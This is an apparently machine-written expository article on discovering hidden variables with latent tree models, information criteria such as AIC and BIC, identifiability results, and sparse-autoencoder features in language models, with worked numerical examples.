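# Discovering hidden variables with information criteria: latent tree search, identifiability and neural network features

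## Hidden variables, latent trees and penalised likelihood

A hidden variable, or latent variable, is a quantity that appears in a statistical model but not in the data. Psychologists use hidden variables for traits such as intelligence, which no test measures directly, and biologists use them for extinct ancestors whose DNA nobody can sequence. Both infer hidden variables from patterns in what they can measure. For example, students who do well on one test tend to do well on others, and a single underlying ability would account for all of these correlations.

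Much of the difficulty in finding hidden variables is knowing when to stop adding them. A model with more hidden variables can always fit the data at least as well, so researchers compare models using an information criterion, which subtracts a penalty for complexity from a measure of fit. One well-studied method applies such a criterion to tree-shaped models, in which the measured variables are the leaves and the hidden variables are the internal nodes. More recently, researchers have looked for hidden variables in the internal states of neural networks, sometimes using an information criterion.

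### From correlations to models

Suppose 200 people take three screening tests for a medical condition that half of them have. Each test comes out positive for 70% of the people with the condition and 30% of those without it, and the tests err independently of one another. Each test will then be positive for about 100 people. If the test results were unrelated, we would expect any two tests to both be positive for 50 people, but here the expected number is 58: 49 with the condition and 9 without. The expected number of people positive on all three tests is 37, compared with 25 if the results were unrelated.

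But within either group, the correlation disappears (49 out of 100 is 70% of 70%). The whole association comes from mixing the two groups, and an investigator who didn't know who had the condition would still see it. Statisticians use the term "local independence" for the lack of association within the groups.

The latent class model turns this into a formula. It has one discrete hidden variable z, whose states are the classes, and n observed variables that are independent once z is fixed:

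P(x) = Σ P(z) × P(x₁ | z) × P(x₂ | z) × … × P(xₙ | z)

The sum runs over the states of z. In the screening example z has two states, so the model needs one number for the prevalence of the condition and two for each test, seven in all. Medical statisticians fit this model when they have no perfect reference test. *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2016) sets it out for three tests, with the hidden disease status as z and each test's sensitivity and specificity as the conditional probabilities. Long before this medical use, in the 1950s, the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld introduced latent class models (Allman, Baños Cervantes and colleagues, 2017, *Maximum likelihood estimation of the Latent Class Model through model boundary decomposition*). Machine learning researchers later took up the same model under the name naive Bayes.

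For continuous measurements the usual counterpart is the factor model. Each observed variable is a weighted sum of hidden variables, the factors, plus some noise of its own:

xᵢ = aᵢ₁z₁ + aᵢ₂z₂ + … + aᵢₖzₖ + εᵢ

The noise terms are independent of each other and of the factors, so any correlation between observed variables must come from the factors. If there is a single factor and all variables are scaled to have variance one, the correlation between xᵢ and xⱼ is the product of their weights.

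Local independence is a strong assumption that real data often violate. Two symptoms, for example, can be related in ways that the disease causing both doesn't explain. Zhang (2002), in *Hierarchical Latent Class Models for Cluster Analysis*, pointed out that if an analyst ignores this, the single hidden variable has to account for the leftover correlation, which can produce spurious classes and a poor fit. He instead allowed several hidden variables, arranged in a rooted tree whose leaves are observed and whose other nodes are hidden. He called these hierarchical latent class models, a name that "latent tree models" replaced from 2008 on.

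In a latent tree model, each variable depends directly only on its parent, so the joint probability of all the variables, hidden and observed, is P(root) times the product of P(variable | parent) over all the other variables. Summing over the hidden variables gives the probability of the data. Any dependence between two observed variables runs along the path that connects them. The latent class model is the special case with one hidden variable. Biologists' evolutionary trees are another special case, in which every branching is binary and all the variables have the same number of states (Zhang and Poon, 2016, *Latent Tree Analysis*).

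Zhang and Poon illustrate the gain by grouping patients with vascular mild cognitive impairment according to 27 symptoms connected with Qi Deficiency, a concept from traditional Chinese medicine. Two of the symptoms, "dry stool or constipation" and "asthenia of defecation", both describe difficulty with defecation. A latent class model has to treat them as independent within each class of patients. The latent tree model places an intermediate hidden variable between these two symptoms and the variable that groups the patients.

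### Fitting a model once its shape is fixed

If the model's structure is known but its probabilities are not, the standard approach is to choose the probabilities that make the data most likely. These maximise the log-likelihood, the sum of ln P(x) over all the samples. If z were in the data, we could find them by counting, for example by calculating the fraction of people in class one who tested positive. But when z is hidden, each P(x) is a sum over classes, so the log-likelihood contains logarithms of sums, and in general no simple formula gives its maximum.

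Expectation-maximisation (EM) gets around this by starting from a guess at the parameter values and alternating two steps. The first step uses Bayes' rule and the current values to compute the probability that each sample belongs to each class. In the screening example, a person with three positive tests has a 93% probability of having the condition under the true values. The second step counts the members of each class, using these probabilities as fractional memberships, so this person adds 0.93 to the count for one class and 0.07 to the other. The new counts give new parameter values, and the two steps repeat until the likelihood barely improves.

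An EM cycle never lowers the likelihood. As *Ten Steps of EM Suffice for Mixtures of Two Gaussians* (2016) explains, the second step maximises a function that lies below the true log-likelihood everywhere and touches it at the current guess, so increasing that function also increases the likelihood. But EM can still stop at a local maximum that is not the highest, and a bad start can leave it far from both the best parameters and the best likelihood. In an extreme case, if the two classes start with identical test probabilities, the first step gives no information about who belongs to which class. The second step then gives both classes the same overall averages, and the algorithm stays there permanently, with a fit no better than a model without the hidden variable.

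The usual precaution is to run EM from several starting points and keep the best result; *hyreg2* (2026), which describes a software package for latent classes, still recommends it. *A Survey on Latent Tree Models and Applications* (Mourad, Sinoquet and colleagues, 2014) tested how many starts are enough and found that the number depends on the model, and that sometimes even a very large number of restarts did not suffice. Any comparison between two models relies on having the best fit of each, so if EM gets stuck on the larger one, a hidden variable that belongs in the model can look useless.

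Even the true maximum of the likelihood can set some probability to exactly zero. Allman and colleagues worked out exact solutions for three binary observed variables and two classes, and in their simulations this happened for the overwhelming majority of datasets. In the screening example, the fitted model would then include a test that never misses a case or never raises a false alarm. In some settings this could happen with high probability even when the model that generated the data had no zero probabilities.

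### Why likelihood needs a penalty

Maximum likelihood cannot be used to choose how many classes or hidden variables a model should have. If one class in a two-class latent class model has weight zero, the model reduces to one in which all the observed variables are independent. The independence model is therefore a special case of the two-class model, so the best two-class fit is at least as good, whatever the data. The same argument applies to each additional class. If every distinct pattern of answers in the data has its own class, the model reproduces the observed frequencies exactly but explains nothing.

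Hence the penalty. The two best-known criteria are Hirotugu Akaike's, from the early 1970s, and the Bayesian information criterion, which Gideon Schwarz published in 1978:

AIC = maximised log-likelihood − d

BIC = maximised log-likelihood − (d/2) ln N

Here d is the number of parameters and N is the number of samples, and a higher score is better. Many textbooks multiply both formulas by −2, which makes lower scores better. The two formulas approximate different quantities.

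AIC estimates predictive accuracy. Parameters tuned to one sample fit that sample better than they will fit the next one. For well-behaved models and large samples, this difference in fit averages about one unit of log-likelihood per parameter, and AIC subtracts it.

BIC approximates the logarithm of the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the data under the model, averaged over a prior distribution on the parameters. This average is low for a model with many parameters if most of their possible values fit the data badly. As the sample size N grows, the range of values that the data allow for each parameter shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. This adds −½ ln N to the logarithm for each parameter, or −(d/2) ln N for d parameters. The derivation assumes that the likelihood has a single smooth peak, which may not hold for models with hidden variables.

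In the screening example, AIC and BIC can disagree. With 200 people whose results match the stated percentages exactly, replacing the three-parameter independence model with the seven-parameter latent class model raises the maximised log-likelihood by 7.0. AIC's penalty for the four extra parameters is 4, so it favours the hidden variable. BIC's penalty is 2 ln 200, or 10.6, so it rejects the hidden variable, even though the condition is real by construction. With 400 people and the same proportions, the gain doubles to 14.1 while BIC's penalty rises only to 12.0, so both criteria favour the hidden variable. AIC's penalty per parameter doesn't grow with sample size, so even with a very large sample it can accept a hidden variable that doesn't exist.

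BIC is the usual choice in work on latent trees, according to Mourad and colleagues, though in principle any such score would do. The latent tree model scored −10,022 on the symptom data, and the latent class model scored −10,164. This large gap is decent evidence that the 27 symptoms have more structure than one grouping of the patients can capture, but not that Qi Deficiency is a real condition. The score compares two descriptions of the same correlations, and a hidden variable in the better description could stand for a physical cause or for two questions on a form that mean nearly the same thing.

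### What there is to choose, and what there is to recover

Besides the probabilities, building a latent tree requires choosing how many hidden variables to include, how many states each has (its cardinality), and which variables are connected to which. These three choices interact, so they are hard to make one at a time.

Suppose six yes-or-no questions depend on two linked hidden variables, three questions on each, and each hidden variable has two states. This tree has 15 parameters. Merging the hidden variables into one with four states, one for each combination, gives a latent class model that can reproduce every distribution the tree can, but has 27 parameters. Extra states can thus stand in for missing hidden variables. If the tree is correct, the likelihood provides little basis for preferring it, so the choice depends almost entirely on the penalty. A search that fixes the wrong number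 of states early on may then add or omit hidden variables for the wrong reasons. Zhang's 2002 algorithm addressed this with a two-level search, which looked for the best cardinalities within each candidate tree before comparing it with the others.

The three decisions make up the structure of the model (Zhang uses the word more narrowly, for the tree without its cardinalities). Recovering the structure does not guarantee recovering the parameters, or vice versa. Suppose we already know the structure, in which one two-state condition lies behind two yes-or-no tests. The table of results has only three free numbers, but the model has five parameters, so many combinations of prevalence and test accuracy fit the table equally well, however much data we collect. Adding a third test makes the parameters recoverable under exact conditions given by identifiability theory, except that the names of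 the two states can still be swapped without changing the fit.

The data may also leave parts of the structure undetermined. Zhang showed that the root of a latent tree can move from one hidden variable to a neighbouring one, reversing the arrow between them, without changing the distribution of the observed variables. Data alone can therefore identify at most an undirected tree, and interpreting the arrows as causes requires a further assumption.

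Identifiability concerns what an investigator could work out from the exact distribution of the observed variables, so none of this depends on sample size. An investigator using a penalised score on a finite sample can learn no more than that, and may learn less.

### Features in neural networks

Besides symptoms or test answers, the observed variables can be numbers computed inside a language model, the kind of neural network behind a chatbot. A language model processes text in short units called tokens, which it passes through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a long vector of numbers, called the activation, for each token. Researchers once hoped to interpret these vectors one number, or neuron, at a time. But single neurons often respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in their review of the field, *Understanding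 AI from the Inside*.

So researchers look for features instead. A feature is a pattern in the activations, often a direction in the space of possible vectors, that someone proposes as the network's representation of one concept. Barez and colleagues say that the strength of a feature should predict the presence of the concept, and that changing the feature should change the network's behaviour accordingly. Usage varies, though. The glossary of *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) reserves "feature" for a true but unknown property of the data, uses "latent" for a component that a method learns, and warns that the two may not coincide.

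The most common tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained on the activations of a larger one. Its encoder turns an activation h into a much longer list of numbers z, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder rebuilds the activation as Dz plus a constant, where D is a matrix called the dictionary and each of its columns is the direction of one candidate feature. Training reduces the squared error of the reconstruction while keeping z sparse. Some versions enforce sparsity by adding a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute values in z, while others keep only the k largest entries, with k commonly between 32 and 150. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) treats the autoencoder as a statistical estimator of an unknown dictionary. In those terms, two training runs on the same data often give different estimates.

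A feature can count as a hidden variable because nobody records its value, and because its presence in some inputs and absence from others would explain why many entries of the activation change together. Barez and colleagues write the assumption as h = Dz + ε, where D and z now stand for the true directions and strengths and ε is noise. This is a factor model, typically with far more factors than observed variables and only a few factors active at a time.

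## 1904–2009: When a hidden variable can be recovered from observed data

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed the first factor model, in which one general ability influenced children's marks in different school subjects. The model was simple enough that the correlations between marks determined how strongly each subject depended on this ability.

### Three correlations and one factor

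Psychologists call the weights in a factor model loadings. Since each correlation is the product of two loadings, three tests give three equations in three unknowns:

ρ₁₂ = a₁a₂,  ρ₁₃ = a₁a₃,  ρ₂₃ = a₂a₃

Multiplying ρ₁₂ by ρ₁₃ and dividing by ρ₂₃ cancels a₂ and a₃, which leaves

a₁² = ρ₁₂ρ₁₃ / ρ₂₃

Suppose the correlations are ρ₁₂ = 0.48, ρ₁₃ = 0.40 and ρ₂₃ = 0.30. Then a₁² = 0.48 × 0.40 / 0.30 = 0.64, so the loading of the first test is 0.8. Dividing 0.48 and 0.40 by 0.8 gives loadings of 0.6 and 0.5 for the other two tests, and their product matches ρ₂₃. The unobserved factor accounts for 64% of the variance in the first test, 36% in the second and 25% in the third. The correlations determine the loadings except for a shared sign, because flipping the signs of all three only reverses the factor's scale and leaves the correlations unchanged.

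Some sets of correlations rule out a single factor. Three tests can have correlations of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.3, but a single factor would then have to explain 163% of the first test's variance (a₁² = 0.49 / 0.30 = 1.63), which is impossible. *Structuring Causal Tree Models with Continuous Variables* (Xu and Pearl, 2013), which dates from 1987, gives the exact conditions under which one factor can account for the correlations among three normally distributed variables. Either all three correlations must be positive or exactly two must be negative, and none can be smaller in size than the product of the other two. The example fails the second condition because 0.3 is smaller than 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. If a correlation exactly equals the product of the other two, one of the loadings is one, so the factor is identical to that test and no hidden variable is needed.

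Three variables can't provide evidence for a factor, though. Any three correlations that meet these conditions have a one-factor solution, because there are as many loadings to adjust as correlations to match. Testing the hypothesis requires a fourth variable.

### Four variables and the tetrad equations

Four variables have six correlations but only four loadings, so a single factor can no longer match whatever turns up. It requires that

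ρ₁₂ρ₃₄ = ρ₁₃ρ₂₄ = ρ₁₄ρ₂₃

because each of these products equals a₁a₂a₃a₄. These are the tetrad equations, and under a single factor they hold whatever the loadings are.

Now suppose there are two hidden variables. The observed variables x₁ and x₂ depend on h₁, while x₃ and x₄ depend on h₂, and the correlation between h₁ and h₂ is 0.5. In a tree of this kind, the correlation between two observed variables is the product of the correlations along the path between them. A path from x₁ or x₂ to x₃ or x₄ crosses the link between h₁ and h₂, so it picks up an extra 0.5. With loadings of 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, the products are:

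| Product | One hidden variable | Two hidden variables |
|---|---|---|
| ρ₁₂ρ₃₄ | 0.48 × 0.20 = 0.096 | 0.48 × 0.20 = 0.096 |
| ρ₁₃ρ₂₄ | 0.40 × 0.24 = 0.096 | 0.20 × 0.12 = 0.024 |
| ρ₁₄ρ₂₃ | 0.32 × 0.30 = 0.096 | 0.16 × 0.15 = 0.024 |

With two hidden variables, only two of the products are equal. The one that differs, ρ₁₂ρ₃₄, shows that x₁ shares a hidden variable with x₂, and x₃ with x₄. If x₁ had shared a hidden variable with x₃ instead, ρ₁₃ρ₂₄ would have differed. Four variables can be split into pairs in three ways, and Xu and Pearl listed the equality that identifies each split, as well as the case in which all three products are equal and one hidden variable is enough.

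The same numbers give the strength of the link between h₁ and h₂. The three-variable formula gives 0.8 for x₁, x₂ and x₃, which is the correlation between x₁ and h₁. For x₁, x₃ and x₄, it gives √(0.20 × 0.16 / 0.20) = 0.4, which is the correlation between x₁ and h₂ because the paths between those three variables meet at h₂. x₁ is connected to h₂ only through h₁, so the strength of the link between h₁ and h₂ must be 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5.

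This all relies on each observed variable depending on just one hidden variable. If every variable depends on both, in general no two of the three products agree, and the correlations no longer determine the loadings. With two uncorrelated factors, the correlation between two variables is aᵢaⱼ + bᵢbⱼ, where a and b are the loadings on the two factors. If we draw each variable as an arrow with coordinates (a, b), rotating all the arrows by the same angle leaves every correlation unchanged. Infinitely many pairs of factors therefore explain the correlations equally well, however many variables we observe. A tree rules out these rotations by allowing each observed variable only one nonzero loading. Hierarchies in which variables can have several parents need other conditions, which researchers worked out mostly in the 2020s.

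### Rebuilding a whole tree

In *Learning Hidden Causes from Empirical Data* (1985), Pearl asked whether this kind of reasoning could recover an entire tree of hidden variables. He assumed that all the variables were binary and that the observed ones were the leaves. He concluded that if such a tree generated the data, the dependencies between pairs of leaves uniquely determine its shape, and an algorithm can find that shape in time proportional to n log n, where n is the number of leaves.

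Pearl gave the details of the construction in a longer article the following year. The paths between any three leaves of a tree meet at exactly one internal node, so the three leaves behave like three tests of a single hidden variable. If two sets of three leaves share the same central node, both sets must give the same probabilities for its states. Comparing the sets of three within a group of four leaves shows how the four pair up, just as the tetrad equations do, and repeating this for further leaves shows where each one attaches. There are 17,550 groups of four among 27 variables, but the algorithm needs only enough of them to locate each leaf.

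Pearl wanted such trees partly because probabilities are quick to update in a tree. If you ask several people in the street for the time and get nearly the same answer from each, you assume that they all follow a standard time, rather than that they have influenced one another. Pearl described causes of this sort as names for auxiliary variables that make the dependencies between visible variables easier to handle, and he suggested that a tree recovered from its leaves could serve as an operational definition of hidden causes. This is a modest notion of a cause, since a variable qualifies by organising the correlations, whether or not anything physical corresponds to it.

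For binary variables, pairwise counts determine the shape of the tree but not all of its probabilities. In the screening example, half of the 200 people had the condition, and each test was positive for 70% of them and 30% of the others. Suppose instead that only 20% of people have the condition, and each test is positive for 90% of them and 40% of the others. Each test is still positive for 100 people, and both tests in any pair are still positive for 58. Only the number of people positive on all three tests changes, from 37 to about 39, so calculating the prevalence requires the three-way counts. Normally distributed variables have no extra information of this kind, because their means, variances and correlations describe them completely.

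Uniqueness also requires the latent tree to be minimal, meaning that removing any hidden variable would change the distribution of the observed variables. Otherwise, anyone could add redundant hidden variables. *Learning Latent Tree Graphical Models* (Choi, Tan and colleagues, 2010) takes two conditions for minimality from Pearl's 1988 book. Every hidden variable must have at least three neighbours, and two linked variables must be neither independent nor perfectly dependent.

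If linked variables are independent, the link does nothing and the tree falls into separate pieces. If they are perfectly dependent, one is a copy of the other. The need for three neighbours is less obvious. A hidden variable with one neighbour is a dead end, and summing over its states removes it without a trace. A hidden variable m with two neighbours, h₁ and h₂, does carry dependence between them. But if its correlations with them are 0.8 and 0.625, the correlation between h₁ and h₂ is 0.5, and a direct link of 0.5 would have exactly the same effect on everything else in the tree. So would a chain of five hidden variables with suitable correlations. With discrete variables the calculation is a sum,

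P(h₂ | h₁) = Σ P(h₂ | m) × P(m | h₁)

and the result is simply another table of conditional probabilities, which a direct link could have had from the start. The missing variable may still have been real. Every species alive today had ancestors between one branching of the evolutionary tree and the next, but the DNA of living species can't show how many.

An exception arises when variables have different numbers of states. Suppose h₁ and h₂ have four states each and are connected through m, which has only two. Any influence between h₁ and h₂ has to pass through m's two states, so not every four-by-four probability table is possible. A direct link has 12 free parameters, while the route through m has 10, so m makes the model simpler. Zhang allows a hidden variable with two neighbours when it saves parameters like this. The exception cannot arise with Pearl's binary variables, and Choi and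 colleagues avoid it by giving every variable the same number of states. Their more basic reason for this choice is that one hidden variable with unlimited states could reproduce any data, making it impossible to recover a more complex structure.

The requirement of three neighbours also limits how many hidden variables a tree can have. A minimal tree with n observed variables, all of them leaves, has at most n − 2 hidden ones. For 27 symptoms, the limit is 25.

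### Three views of a discrete variable

Many hidden variables have more than two states, so the formulas for binary variables don't cover them. The main result for these variables is Joseph Kruskal's 1977 theorem on breaking three-way tables of numbers into simple parts.

Such a result needs three variables because a two-way table leaves the parameters of a latent class model with two or more classes undetermined. The table of joint probabilities for two items is a product of two matrices, one for each item, with the class sizes absorbed into one of them. Inserting a matrix and its inverse between the two gives different factors with the same product, which is the rotation problem of factor analysis in another form. Before Kruskal proved the theorem, researchers knew that some methods for three-way arrays gave solutions free of arbitrary rotation, and he had studied this property in *More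 Factors than Subjects, Tests and Treatments*.

The theorem uses one matrix per item. Each row belongs to a class, and contains the probability of each answer for members of that class. The Kruskal rank of the matrix is the largest number I such that every set of I rows is linearly independent, meaning that no row in the set is a weighted sum of the others. If there are r classes, all of them with positive probability, and the three matrices have Kruskal ranks I₁, I₂ and I₃, then

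I₁ + I₂ + I₃ ≥ 2r + 2

guarantees that the three-way table determines all the parameters, apart from the naming of the classes.

In the screening example, the two rows of each matrix are (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7). Neither is a multiple of the other, so each matrix has a Kruskal rank of 2. The three ranks sum to 6, exactly the 2 × 2 + 2 that the theorem requires. If one of the tests is no better than a coin toss, its two rows are identical and its Kruskal rank is 1, so the sum falls to 5. Recovery does fail in this case, because only two informative tests remain and two are not enough. It was much harder to settle whether recovery always fails when the condition is not met. *On Uniqueness in CANDECOMP/PARAFAC* (ten Berge and Sidiropoulos, 2002) reported that earlier attempts had proved the condition necessary only for one or two components, but that nobody had found a counterexample.

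Three binary items can't satisfy Kruskal's condition when there are three or more classes. Each item's matrix has two columns, so its Kruskal rank is at most 2 and the three ranks sum to at most 6, but three classes require a sum of at least 8. The theorem covers only three variables, so it doesn't directly apply to a larger set of binary items. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, sorted the items into three groups and treated each group as one item with many possible answers. For example, two yes-or-no questions become a single question with four answers. The groups are independent within each class because the original items are, so Kruskal's theorem applies to them.

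If the three groups have κ₁, κ₂ and κ₃ possible combinations of answers, almost all parameter values are recoverable when

min(r, κ₁) + min(r, κ₂) + min(r, κ₃) ≥ 2r + 2

Take four classes and five binary items, in groups of two, two and one. The groups have 4, 4 and 2 combinations, and 4 + 4 + 2 = 10, which is just enough. With four items the only possible grouping is two, one and one, which gives 4 + 2 + 2 = 8 and falls short. For p binary items, choosing the best grouping leads to a simple rule:

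p ≥ 2⌈log₂ r⌉ + 1

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up to a whole number. The rule is sufficient, and fewer items might do. A lower limit comes from counting, since a model can't be recoverable if it has more parameters than the table of answers has free numbers.

| Classes | Fewest binary items that counting allows | Binary items that the rule guarantees are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 |
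| 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 8 | 6 | 7 |
| 16 | 7 | 9 |

For four classes the two numbers are the same, so the minimum is five items. For three classes, four items would pass the parameter count, with 14 parameters against 15 free numbers, but Allman and colleagues point to an example by the statistician Leo Goodman which shows that four items are not enough. The distributions the model can produce have only 13 dimensions, so one dimension of the parameters has no effect on the data. A model can therefore pass the parameter count even though its parameters can't be recovered.

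These guarantees are also generic, meaning they hold for all parameter values except a set of measure zero. Parameters picked at random from a continuous range have no chance of being an exception. The coin-toss test is an exception, and so is a model in which two classes give identical answers, because people can move from one class to the other without changing anything observable. Because of such exceptions, statisticians had classified mixtures of binary items as non-identifiable, even while biologists used them to identify bacteria, apparently without trouble. Allman and colleagues resolved this contradiction by showing that the older definition of identifiability was too strict for practical purposes. They assume that the number of classes is known and do not address how to determine it.

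Their grouping idea also explains why three neighbours matter in a tree. Removing a hidden variable with three neighbours splits the tree into three parts, and the leaves in each part provide one view of that variable. The same idea applies to hidden Markov models, which describe sequences, because the hidden state at each moment has three neighbours, namely the previous state, the next state and the current observation. Allman and colleagues used the past, the present and the future as the three views. They showed that when the hidden state has four possible values and each observation has two, the distribution of seven consecutive observations generically determines the parameters. If each observation has three possible values, five observations are enough.

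### The direction of the arrows and the number of states

The root of a latent tree can move to a neighbouring hidden variable without changing the distribution of the observed data. Zhang calls this root walking, and it only requires Bayes' rule. Suppose the root h₁ is in state 1 with probability 0.4, and its child h₂ is in state 1 with probability 0.9 when h₁ is, and 0.4 when it isn't. Both variables are then in state 1 with probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. If h₂ is the root instead, it is in state 1 with probability 0.6, and h₁ is in state 1 with probability 0.6 when h₂ is, and 0.1 when it isn't. Both are again in state 1 with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The other three combinations also keep their probabilities, so nothing else in the tree has to change.

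Both versions have three parameters for these two variables, so they get the same likelihood and penalty. Repeating the step can move the root to any hidden variable. A tree with ten hidden variables therefore represents ten rooted models that are indistinguishable however much data is available.

The arrows are reversible because no variable in a rooted tree has two parents. If two arrows from unconnected variables met at a third, the parents would be independent but would become dependent once we knew their child's value. No rooted tree implies that pattern, and we can sometimes detect it in data. Directed graphs with the same conditional independences belong to the same Markov equivalence class, and all the rooted versions of a tree belong to one such class. Zhang advised choosing the root using domain knowledge and the purpose of the analysis. Researchers stopped calling these models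 hierarchical partly because they couldn't find the root from data. Mourad and colleagues note that the model doesn't inherently reveal a hierarchy.

The number of states is a different matter, because here there is a limit on what could be useful. For a hidden variable H with neighbours Z₁ to Zₖ, and with |H| standing for the number of states of H, Zhang requires that

|H| ≤ (|Z₁| × |Z₂| × … × |Zₖ|) / max |Zᵢ|

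If H has one state for each combination of values of all its neighbours except the one with the most states, its state can specify those values exactly, and the remaining neighbour can depend on them in any way. Further states would add parameters but no new distributions. Zhang calls a model regular if all its hidden variables satisfy this bound and those with two neighbours also satisfy the stricter one about saving parameters. He proved that for any irregular model there is another with fewer parameters and the same distribution of observed variables.

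The bound is loose. A hidden variable whose neighbours are three yes-or-no tests can have up to 8 / 2 = 4 states, but the four-state model has 15 parameters and the table of results has only seven free numbers. A regular model therefore may not be recoverable from the data. With 27 yes-or-no items attached to one hidden variable, the bound is 2²⁶, or about 67 million states. Regularity is mainly useful because it makes the set of candidate models finite, since otherwise a search could go on adding states forever. The set can still be very large. Zhang's upper limit on the number of regular tree shapes is 2 to the power 3n², which for six observed variables is about 3 × 10³².

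### From exact distributions to finite samples

All these results assume that the distribution is known exactly. Allman and colleagues call identifiability a prerequisite of statistical inference, but knowing that a model is identifiable is little help in predicting how much data an estimate will need.

In a sample of 200 people, a true correlation of 0.30 has a standard error of about 0.06. Suppose the sample gives 0.19, and the other two correlations come out at exactly 0.48 and 0.40. The squared loading is then 0.48 × 0.40 / 0.19 = 1.01, which is impossible, even though a single factor generated the data. Tetrad equations also almost never hold exactly in a sample, so the investigator has to decide how large a discrepancy to tolerate. If the two hidden variables in the earlier example were correlated at 0.9 instead of 0.5, the products would be 0.096 and 0.078, and it would be easy to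 mistake two hidden variables for one.

Pearl's method assumes that the correlations are known exactly, which he listed as a restrictive assumption. Choi and colleagues, citing his 1988 book, report that the algorithm finds the right tree in the limit of unlimited data but performs poorly when only samples are available. Their own distance-based methods also build trees from pairwise dependencies, and they gave estimates of how many samples these methods need.

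The alternative version of the screening example is just as hard to rule out. In a sample of 200, the expected number of people with three positive tests is 37 under one version and about 39 under the other, but chance alone moves this count by five or six. Even if the results matched the original percentages exactly, the data would be only 2.7 times as likely under the true parameter values as under the false ones. With 2,000 people the ratio would be nearly 19,000, although Kruskal's theorem applies equally at both sample sizes.

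Weak tests make the hidden variable even harder to recover from a sample. If each test were positive for 55% of people with the condition and 45% of those without it, Kruskal's condition would still hold, and we could still recover everything from the exact probabilities. But among 200 people, with half affected as before, we would expect two tests to both be positive for 50.5 people, compared with 50 if the condition didn't exist. These parameter values aren't in the exceptional set, but they are too close to it for us to tell the difference with a realistic sample.

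The exceptional set also matters when deciding whether to add a hidden variable. If there is no hidden condition and we fit two classes anyway, the classes can be identical, and then any prevalence fits equally well. The larger model's parameters are therefore unidentifiable when the smaller model is correct. Although the exceptional set has measure zero, we can't ignore it here, because one of the two hypotheses being compared is that the extra variable doesn't exist.

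Zhang proved a result that connects identifiability to penalised scores. If the model that generated the data is parsimonious (no model with fewer parameters gives the same distribution), its penalised score will exceed that of any model not equivalent to it once the sample is large enough. The theorem compares models with specified parameter values, but in practice investigators have to estimate the parameters from the same data. It also gives no minimum sample size, and in the original screening example 200 people were too few for BIC.

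## 2000–2012: Searching over trees with the BIC score

Leaving a hidden variable out of a model makes the other variables look more directly dependent on one another than they are. Suppose three causes influence a hidden variable, which influences three symptoms, and all seven variables are binary. This network has six links and 17 parameters. Without the hidden variable, the network has to link every cause to every symptom and the symptoms to one another, which takes 12 links and 59 parameters. In *Discovering Hidden Variables* (2000), Elidan, Lotner and colleagues used this example to suggest looking for hidden variables wherever a network learned from data has a dense cluster of links.

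Their method began with an ordinary search for a Bayesian network over the observed variables alone. A Bayesian network is a directed graph in which each variable depends directly on its parents. The method then looked for groups in which each variable had links to at least half of the group. For each group, it made a new hidden variable the parent of all the members, removed the links between them, and redirected any links from outside the group to the hidden variable. A further search adjusted the links around the hidden variable. The method kept the hidden variable if the new network had a better score, based on the marginal likelihood.

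To test this, Elidan and colleagues generated data from two published networks, one for assessing car insurance applications and one for monitoring intensive care patients, and deleted a central variable from each dataset. In most cases the network with a proposed hidden variable scored higher than the one learned without it. In 12 of 13 comparisons it also scored higher than the network that had generated the data, although the generating network predicted new data better. Even a perfect search for the highest score could therefore have returned the wrong structure, at least with the 1,000 to 10,000 samples in these tests.

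They also tested the method on real data. In 1,516 days of price changes for 20 US technology stocks, it found a hidden variable behind Microsoft, Intel, Dell, Cisco and Yahoo. These stocks were more likely to rise in one of its states and more likely to stay unchanged in the other. In records of 2,302 tuberculosis patients in San Francisco, one state of the hidden variable combined two very different groups: older, HIV-negative Asians born abroad and younger, HIV-positive black patients born in the US. Elidan and colleagues believed that a third state would have separated them. *Learning the Dimensionality of Hidden Variables*, which Elidan and Friedman published the following year, gave a fast algorithm for choosing the number of states, according to Zhang.

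The method relies on the initial search finding the clusters. With little data, a search over observed variables adds few links, and Elidan and colleagues acknowledged that their approach doesn't work in that case.

### A search that starts with one hidden variable

Zhang's algorithm searches only over latent trees, starting from the latent class model, which already has a hidden variable. The search uses hill climbing. At each step, the algorithm builds all the models that are one small change away from the current one, fits each with EM and calculates its score. If the best candidate scores higher than the current model, it becomes the current model. Otherwise the search stops.

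In the 2002 version, these changes affected only the shape of the tree. Within each shape, a second hill climb started with the minimum number of states (usually two) and added one at a time. Zhang and Kočka's *Efficient Learning of Hierarchical Latent Class Models* (2004) merged the two searches into one with five moves.

One move adds a hidden variable by picking an existing hidden variable h and two of its neighbours, then inserting the new variable between h and those two. The new variable has as many states as h, so it can copy h exactly and give the same distribution as before. The best possible fit therefore can't get worse. Considering only pairs of neighbours keeps the number of candidates manageable. With 42 observed variables attached to one hidden variable, there are 861 pairs, but more than two trillion ways to divide the variables into two groups of at least two.

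Another move relocates a node by detaching it from one hidden variable and attaching it to an adjacent one. This makes up for the restriction to pairs. For example, the search can turn one hidden variable with six children into two with three children each by splitting off two children and then moving a third across.

The search can also add a state to a hidden variable, which again can't worsen the best fit. The other two moves delete a state from a hidden variable that has more than two states, or delete a hidden variable and attach its other neighbours to one of the hidden variables next to it. Deletions can't improve the fit, but they reduce the penalty. After every move, the algorithm simplifies any model that breaks the bound on the number of states.

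Zhang proved that adding, removing and relocating nodes can turn any regular tree shape into any other. A hill climb may still not reach every shape from its starting model, because it only takes steps that improve the score.

### One decision in full

Suppose we have 1,000 people's answers to six yes-or-no questions. The starting model has one hidden variable with two states. It has 13 parameters, one for the sizes of the two classes and two for each question. A model with two linked two-state hidden variables, each connected to three of the questions, has 15 parameters, one for the first hidden variable, two for its link to the second, and two for each question.

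BIC's penalty is ½ ln 1000 per parameter, so the total penalty for the two extra parameters is ln 1000, or 6.91. Adding the second hidden variable improves the BIC score only if it raises the maximised log-likelihood by more than this, making the data more than 1,000 times as likely. For AIC, the log-likelihood would have to rise by only 2, making the data about seven times as likely.

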